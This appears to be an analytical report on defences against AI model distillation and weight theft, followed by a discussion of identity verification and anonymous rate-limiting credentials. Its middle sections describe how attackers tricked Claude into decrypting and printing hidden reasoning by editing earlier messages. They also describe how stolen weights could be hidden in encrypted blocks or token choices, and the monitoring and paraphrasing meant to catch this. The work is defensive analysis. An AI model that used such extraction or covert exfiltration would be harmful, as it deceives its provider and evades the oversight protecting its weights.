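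Shared evidence is most useful when it is hard for the attacker to replace. Internet addresses and card numbers change quickly. A fixed instruction repeated across millions of requests is also easy to change, but the distiller has to know that it has become a giveaway. Sharing evidence between companies also does nothing about a provider that doesn't take part. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report (许, 2026), notes that Anthropic acknowledged in October that distillers are paying customers and that defences are expensive, so a company has a financial reason to do nothing.

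Sharing matters less for weight theft, where other companies can mostly help by recognising the partner's accounts.

### Keeping the reasoning out of reach

Anthropic tested how much a model's reasoning helps a distiller by training a student model on Claude Opus 4.8's output. The student scored 80.4% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified when trained with the full reasoning, and 71.8% when trained with summaries of it. The 8.6-point gap is large for this test, but the lower score is still strong. How much of the benefit the summaries removed depends on the student's score before training. A student that started at 50%, for example, would have kept 72% of the gain.

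When Claude reasons before answering, the API returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's program can't read the block but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers edited the messages that came before the block and got Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they aren't, it returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it. A distiller can't get past this check by opening a new account.

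On four models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's check applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, so an attacker with an older account might avoid it. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there, but the exemption makes older accounts more attractive to steal or rent. On its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

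Another rule puts attackers who split their work across accounts at a disadvantage. On several models, only the account that created a thinking block, or one officially linked to it, can use that block. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't use that account's blocks in an unlinked one.

Honest developers also have to adapt. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing older messages with a summary, and others insert reminders or change the available tools partway through. Any of these edits can now trigger an error. Developers can avoid it by dropping the affected blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can use significantly more output tokens. It also offers new features that make the common edits safely. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to change anything.

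OpenAI has made similar changes. Its API drops earlier reasoning when somebody edits the messages before it, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Classifiers also check whether the model is leaking reasoning through the commands it sends to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

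More accounts can partly make up for a low success rate. A distiller needs about two attempts per success at a 54% success rate, and 500 at 0.2%. If each attempt costs 10 cents, the cost per success rises from 19 cents to $50. A distiller with many accounts could still make that many attempts, but only if failures are cheap and don't lead to bans.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise software agents. The reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it the agent may do damage before anyone intervenes. This is a real drawback, and a summary reduces it only if it includes the warning signs.

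Withholding reasoning can also help against weight theft, since text that stays inside the data centre can't be used to carry weights out. Encrypted blocks lack this advantage because they still travel to the customer and back. Encrypted data looks random, so a compromised server could fill a block with stolen weights and nobody without the key could tell. Greenblatt's version avoids this by storing the reasoning inside the data centre and referring to it with an ID, but this requires more complicated software.

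### What Anthropic measured

Preserved thinking is one of the defences Anthropic described on October 12, 2026. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. The third penalises repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since September 24, customers have had to pay for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

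The 90–99% reduction that Anthropic reported is a 10- to 100-fold drop in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers can still keep the final answers and any summaries, so the figure doesn't show that they collect 90–99% fewer answers. It also covers only the extraction that Anthropic recognises.

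A large reduction can still leave millions of exchanges. Anthropic attributed about 186 million exchanges to Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek that summer. If exchanges fell by the same proportion as reasoning tokens did, between 2 and 19 million would remain over a similar period. The upper figure is more than the total in the February disclosure.

Anthropic published the result six weeks after it began applying preserved thinking to new accounts, so distillers had little time to look for ways around it. Still, a tighter rate limit could not have matched the tenfold drop against accounts that averaged 26 exchanges a day.

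Anthropic also reportedly banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. An attacker can collect very little from an account that lasts only two hours. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens by turning this business away. At the output price of $40 per million tokens used earlier, each trillion would be worth $40 million, though many of these tokens were probably cheaper.

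A false-positive rate below 0.1% can still be a nuisance. If it applies to each request separately, an agent that makes 200 requests in one job has up to an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block, for which the customer pays. In practice, the mistakes probably affect mainly a few developers whose work resembles extraction.

### Can a distiller do without the reasoning?

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers test these defences too early. A typical test trains a student model on the protected output and measures it immediately, but a real distiller would keep training it. After further reinforcement learning, some defences that had looked effective stopped working. Data that was easy to obtain through existing APIs produced as much improvement as the full hidden reasoning. The paper concludes that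 a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

In OpenAI's results, by contrast, student models learned coding and defensive security work better from exact reasoning than from summaries, even after reinforcement learning. But O'Shei describes this reinforcement learning as "lightweight", so the two findings may differ only because the students received different amounts of further training. If so, protecting the reasoning would not prevent a good copy, but distillers would need more computing power to make one, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of it. This would most hinder distillers with few advanced chips.

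Javaheri and colleagues also suggest that defences that work on whole batches of answers could do better than those that protect each answer separately. A provider could apply such a defence across accounts only if it knew which accounts belonged to the same attacker.

### Giving suspects worse answers

The remaining step in the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is to "subtly alter" responses to suspected distillers to make the responses less useful to them. The provider could leave out useful steps or give a lower-quality answer instead of refusing a request. A distiller who didn't notice would spend money training on bad material.

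The agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting countermeasures. Having many accounts makes it easier to detect deliberately degraded answers, because a distiller can send the same problems through 20 accounts and compare the scores. If three accounts score much lower than the others, the distiller can discard their answers and learn which accounts the provider suspects.

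Mild alterations to a model's outputs may do little harm to a student model trained on them. Only about half of the solutions that Muennighoff and colleagues used for training were correct, yet their student model still improved greatly. The provider would probably have to spoil the reasoning rather than just the final result, which is easier to notice.

The bigger problem is the harm to innocent customers. In the earlier example with 100 guilty accounts among a million, about 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged accounts were innocent. A throttled customer can see that the service is slower, but a customer given altered answers may unknowingly put faulty code into a product. Anthropic's hidden restriction on AI research in June 2026 caused an outcry, although the company expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". A provider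 would need far stronger evidence to justify altering answers than to justify throttling, and once it has that evidence, it can usually ban the account.

Altering answers makes more sense against weight theft, because the provider can alter everyone's answers without making them worse. A separate server could paraphrase each answer before sending it, which would destroy most data hidden in the choice of words. Greenblatt notes that the known hiding methods that survive paraphrasing carry very little data. However, the thief would have to be kept from controlling the paraphrasing server, and customers who need exact code or quotations couldn't use it.

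## What do identity checks cost honest users, and can anonymous credentials replace them?

Most people who have to pass a document check are honest, so honest users bear most of the burden. A provider can reduce that burden by asking fewer customers for documents. It may also be able to limit each person's use without learning their name.

### Customers who can't pass

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) reports that about 850 million people have no official identity document. Most of them are unlikely to buy API access, so the figure overstates how many customers a provider would lose by requiring one, but those customers could well include refugees who write software.

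People with identity documents can also fail the check. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs or mobile driver's licences, so someone waiting for a replacement card may have no valid ID to submit. Customers get several attempts, and those who still fail can contact the company.

Customers can also lose their account after passing the check, since Anthropic may ban a verified account if the owner created it in an unsupported location. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), an update to Anthropic's usage policy, effective November 12, clarifies which people and businesses these regional restrictions cover. The restrictions hinder distillers but also shut out students and programmers in the same countries who have nothing to do with distillation.

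Small developers have less choice than large companies. The Chinese news article *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (Huxiu, 2026) says OpenAI's document check has made it much harder to get started, and that honest developers must let their identity be linked to their request history. OpenAI also limits how many organisations one document can verify, so a freelancer with separate organisations for two clients couldn't get both approved at once.

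### Customers who need anonymity

A journalist investigating a government may ask a model questions they don't want linked to their name. A provider that has checked the journalist's passport can make that link, and a court can demand the records. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an article by the US law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a copyright case in which a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve all its chat logs, including those that users had deleted. It also warns that someone can identify people from their prompts by searching for users who discussed a particular topic.

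An unverified account isn't fully anonymous, because a payment card or internet address often identifies the user. But Adler and colleagues point out that people also need to believe they are anonymous before they will speak freely. A document check can destroy that belief even if nobody looks at the records.

### Leaked documents

Verification creates copies of documents that thieves can steal. The chat platform Discord suffered a breach in October 2025 and emailed users whose government IDs had leaked, according to Fortune (2026). The following February, Discord announced that users would have to verify their age through the company Persona to use certain features. Users quickly brought up the October breach, and Discord amended its announcement the next day.

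Gioino (2026) reports that researchers that month found nearly 2,500 files openly accessible on the internet that belonged to Persona, which also checks identities for Anthropic. The files were front-end code, which runs in a user's browser, so this was less serious than a leak of passports. But they showed that Persona compared faces with watchlists, which someone proving their age might not expect.

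Anthropic leaves customers' documents and selfies on Persona's systems and says it doesn't copy them. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who customers are, but according to the same page, Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

### How users reacted

Anthropic's first identity checks, in April 2026, resembled those of a bank, according to the Free Press Journal. User pushback grew in June, when the company announced a broader privacy policy. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes an AI-written summary of a Reddit thread. The summary described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the policy. Some users objected to Persona because Peter Thiel's venture firm had invested in it. Persona's chief operating officer had earlier said that Thiel has no role in running the company.

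Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* describes similar complaints about a selfie check in ChatGPT, some from people who wanted to switch to models on their own computers. In September, several Hacker News users said they would cancel Claude rather than verify their identity, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026).

These reactions show that the checks annoy some customers, but not how many. People who post complaints are not a random sample, and those who threaten to cancel may not do it. Most of the complaints also seem to come from chatbot users rather than API users.

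### Why providers accept these costs

Anthropic says responsible use of powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it. The company wants to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet its legal obligations. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also cites growing abuse by cybercriminals and new regulation.

Account abuse is common enough to be a real problem. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups at AI companies. Many of these people may only have wanted another free trial, but the paper also describes software that turns free access into an API. One program, Aurora, does this with the version of ChatGPT that requires no login. Another can spread requests over several DeepSeek accounts to use all their allowances. A provider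 that offers anonymous access without a reliable limit per person is therefore likely to serve programs like these.

Not every attacker needs to be identified in advance. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) discusses a hacker who used Claude Code and other tools to attack South Korean financial firms. The security company CrowdStrike traced a suspect through files he had left open on the internet. Avis argues that an identity register would have done no better. That is probably true in this case, but we can't infer much from it about attackers who cover their tracks.

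### Asking fewer people

A provider can wait until something looks wrong before asking for documents. Anthropic's spokesperson said the June policy applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Verification would let these users appeal instead of losing their accounts. It's still intrusive for them, as Constantin emphasises in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026).

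In the earlier example with a million accounts, a provider that checked only flagged customers would request documents from about 1,090 people instead of a million. About 1,000 of them would be innocent, but they could clear themselves by passing the check. A customer who couldn't pass could keep a throttled account. However, a careful attacker with many accounts may never trigger a flag.

Alternatively, the provider can ask for documents only above a certain volume. This protects light users, but an attacker can stay below the threshold on many accounts. Suppose an unverified account costs an attacker 20 cents and a verified one costs $100, the illustrative prices used earlier. If verified customers can receive 1.44 million tokens a day, a distiller who wants 100 million in one day needs 70 verified accounts, for $7,000. If unverified customers can receive 10,000 tokens a day, the distiller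 can buy 10,000 unverified accounts for $2,000 and avoid the check.

The verified accounts are cheaper only if the unverified allowance is below 2,880 tokens a day, or about four pages. That is enough to try out a service but too little for regular work.

Providers can also tie checks to particular risks. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives organisations access to security work its ordinary models block. Avis reports that the programme has three tiers, Anthropic verifies every applicant, and the US government helps review the top tier. OpenAI has concentrated on intermediaries. Since November 20, services that give other people direct access to its models need its approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features don't need it.

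### Limiting a person without naming them

Anonymous credentials let a provider recognise that two accounts belong to the same person without learning who that person is. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a person once and gives them a digital credential with a secret key. The person can then use an AI service like this:

1. Their device combines the secret key with the name of the service and the date to produce a pseudonym.
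2. The device sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the service that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
3. The service counts all output against the pseudonym and stops at the daily limit.
4. The next day, the device produces a new pseudonym and the count starts again.

Someone with 1,000 accounts still has only one pseudonym per day, so all the accounts share one allowance. The issuer knows the person's name and the service sees what they do with the credential, but neither learns both.

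Adler and colleagues call this general kind of credential a "personhood credential" and set two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one, and nobody should be able to link a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. In their version, a person has a different pseudonym at each service and can keep each one indefinitely.

Each issuer limits a person to one credential, but someone who qualifies with ten issuers can get ten allowances from an AI provider that accepts them all. Accepting only one issuer solves this but gives that issuer a lot of power. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. An issuer that relies on government documents would also exclude the same people as a passport check, though other issuers could use biometrics or a person's social connections instead.

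Personhood credentials don't eliminate document checks, but one check can serve many websites, which leaves fewer copies for thieves to steal.

Some of the groundwork for anonymous credentials exists. Adler and colleagues cite British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant example. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites EU rules for digital identity wallets, a 2025 European Commission paper on pseudonyms for those wallets, and a protocol for issuing anonymous rate-limited credentials. But Anthropic's current identity check accepts only physical documents, so it would reject a digital wallet.

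### Tickets that can't be linked

A daily pseudonym still lets the service connect everything a person asks that day. Another method, k-times anonymous authentication, hides even this by giving each request its own code. *STAR* (2026) defines the code as:

h = PRF(t, cnt ‖ usk)

Here t is the current period, cnt is the request number, usk is the user's secret key, and ‖ joins two values. PRF is a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The user also proves that the key belongs to a registered member and that cnt is below the limit K. If K is 1,000, each user can produce exactly 1,000 valid codes per period. The service rejects any code it has already seen, but can't tell which codes came from the same person.

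An AI provider would need to make each code worth a fixed amount of output rather than one request. With 1,000 tokens per code, a limit of 1,440 codes a day would cap each person at 1.44 million tokens a day.

Apple already uses rate-limited anonymous tokens in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its devices. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) found that a token-granting token, or TGT, provides one-time tokens for about 1,000 requests a day. In the paper's tests, 400 consecutive requests a day were enough to trigger another check, which can disable a TGT for one to two months.

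The researchers could also extract six TGTs from one device before Apple stopped issuing more, enough for up to 6,000 requests a day if the other check didn't block them. Anonymous rate limiting therefore works in a real AI service, but Apple's version ties TGTs to devices, and a person can own several.

### Exposing users who exceed the limit

A rate-limiting nullifier reveals a user's secret key if they use the same ticket twice. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose this for AI APIs. A user deposits money through a program on a blockchain and gets numbered tickets. For each request, the user's device turns the message into a number x and sends x along with:

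y = k + a × x

The secret key is k, and a is a number calculated from the key and the ticket number. One pair of x and y doesn't reveal k, because many combinations of k and a would fit. Two requests with the same ticket give two points on one line, which is enough to find k. For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give an a of 3 and a k of 7. Real keys are far too large to guess. Anyone who finds a user's key this way can claim that user's deposit.

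A single provider can reject a ticket it has seen before. Exposing the user who reused the ticket is more useful when several servers accept tickets and compare their records later.

This proposal ties the number of requests to the amount of money deposited, not to the number of people. With a $100 deposit and a maximum price of 20 cents per request, a user can make at least 500 requests. A distiller who deposits $1 million can make at least 5 million, from one account or from thousands. To stop distillers from splitting their requests across accounts, the provider would have to require a one-per-person credential at registration.

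Crapis and Buterin also suggest a second deposit that the provider can destroy if a user breaks its rules. The provider can't keep the money, so it can't profit from false accusations. If this deposit were $100, losing 1,000 accounts a day would cost an attacker $100,000 a day, and nobody would have to show a passport. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would also lose $100, and some people couldn't afford the deposit.

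In a reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer points out that response times, answer lengths and other technical details could let the provider work out which requests came from the same person. The engineer suggests selling answers in a few fixed sizes, at an extra cost of about 20–40% for unused tokens. Another commenter argues that a long-term user's prompts will eventually identify them, and that OpenAI couldn't adopt the scheme because of laws on identifying customers.

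Nullifiers for AI APIs are at an early stage. One group's demonstration of the proposal leaves out the anonymous rate limiting and penalties. *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised design for controlling access to a blockchain network rather than an AI API.

### Counting suspicious tokens under a pseudonym

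Unlinkable requests protect honest users well, but they also stop the provider from combining weak evidence across requests. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under changing pseudonyms, which is a compromise because the provider can still combine evidence within each period. The provider creates each pseudonym by hashing the user's ID or API key with a secret key, so nobody without the secret key can reproduce it. Changing the secret key gives every user a new pseudonym. The threshold for a closer review is B suspicious tokens in one period.

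In the earlier example, a million honest tokens include about 100 odd ones, with a standard deviation of 10. If an account receives a million tokens a week, the provider could set the threshold B at 150. A thief who stays just below it can add about 50 odd tokens a week, which carry about 106 bytes at 17 bits each. Even 20,000 such accounts could leak only about 2 megabytes a week this way, though a thief could leak more through near-ties that pass the check. B would have to rise with an account's traffic.

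Changing the pseudonyms makes slow thefts harder to notice. A thief who adds 20 unusual tokens a week is only two standard deviations above normal in any one week, which often happens by chance. Over a year under one pseudonym, the excess would grow to 14 standard deviations. A provider could catch such thieves by keeping each pseudonym for longer, but users would have somewhat less privacy.

The scheme protects users from employees who see only the counts, but not from the company, because anyone with the secret key and a list of accounts can match pseudonyms to accounts. Deleting each key when its period ends would prevent later matching, unless other records still connect the requests to accounts. Pseudonyms based on API keys also don't help against account splitting, because each account gets its own pseudonym. A pseudonym from a personhood credential would group a person's accounts together.

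### Can anonymous credentials replace identity checks?

How well anonymous credentials work depends largely on how long each pseudonym lasts:

| | Verified name | One lasting pseudonym per service | New pseudonym each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit per person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence can build up | Indefinitely | Indefinitely, at one service | Only within each period |
| Bans last | Yes | Until the person gets a new credential | Only until the period ends |
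| Provider can trace a culprit | Yes, if the name is real | No | No |

None of these options stops people from lending or selling their credentials. Anonymity may make this more common, because a lender's name is no longer on the account. Adler and colleagues require that credentials expire or that holders regularly verify themselves again, so a buyer has to keep paying the original holder. *Clear Human Web* cites research on anonymous tokens designed to be non-transferable. It also cites a study of AI agents hiring humans, a practice that could make lenders easier to recruit. A distiller would still need a separate person for each allowance.

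A lasting pseudonym makes bans effective, but it also makes mistaken bans more serious. Someone wrongly banned can't open another account, so they need a good way to appeal.

A bigger weakness is the difficulty of tracing attackers. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify whom to sue when someone's AI agent causes harm. Likewise, the provider could ban a weight thief's outside partner but wouldn't have a name to give the police. A nullifier doesn't solve this, because it exposes a key only when someone reuses a ticket, and a thief can stay within the limit. An issuer could keep a way to reveal names under a court order, but users would then have to trust both the issuer and the courts.

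Identity checks are hardest to replace for company accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI set rate limits per organisation, while personhood credentials belong to individuals. A small company may legitimately need far more output than one person's allowance, and automated systems often run with nobody there to show a credential. Providers would still have to check who owns these companies.

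However, anonymous credentials could help AI providers check the people that companies serve. A reseller can invent 1,000 user IDs for one distiller. If the provider required a valid personhood credential for each end user, the reseller would have to find 1,000 real people, though the provider wouldn't need to learn their names.
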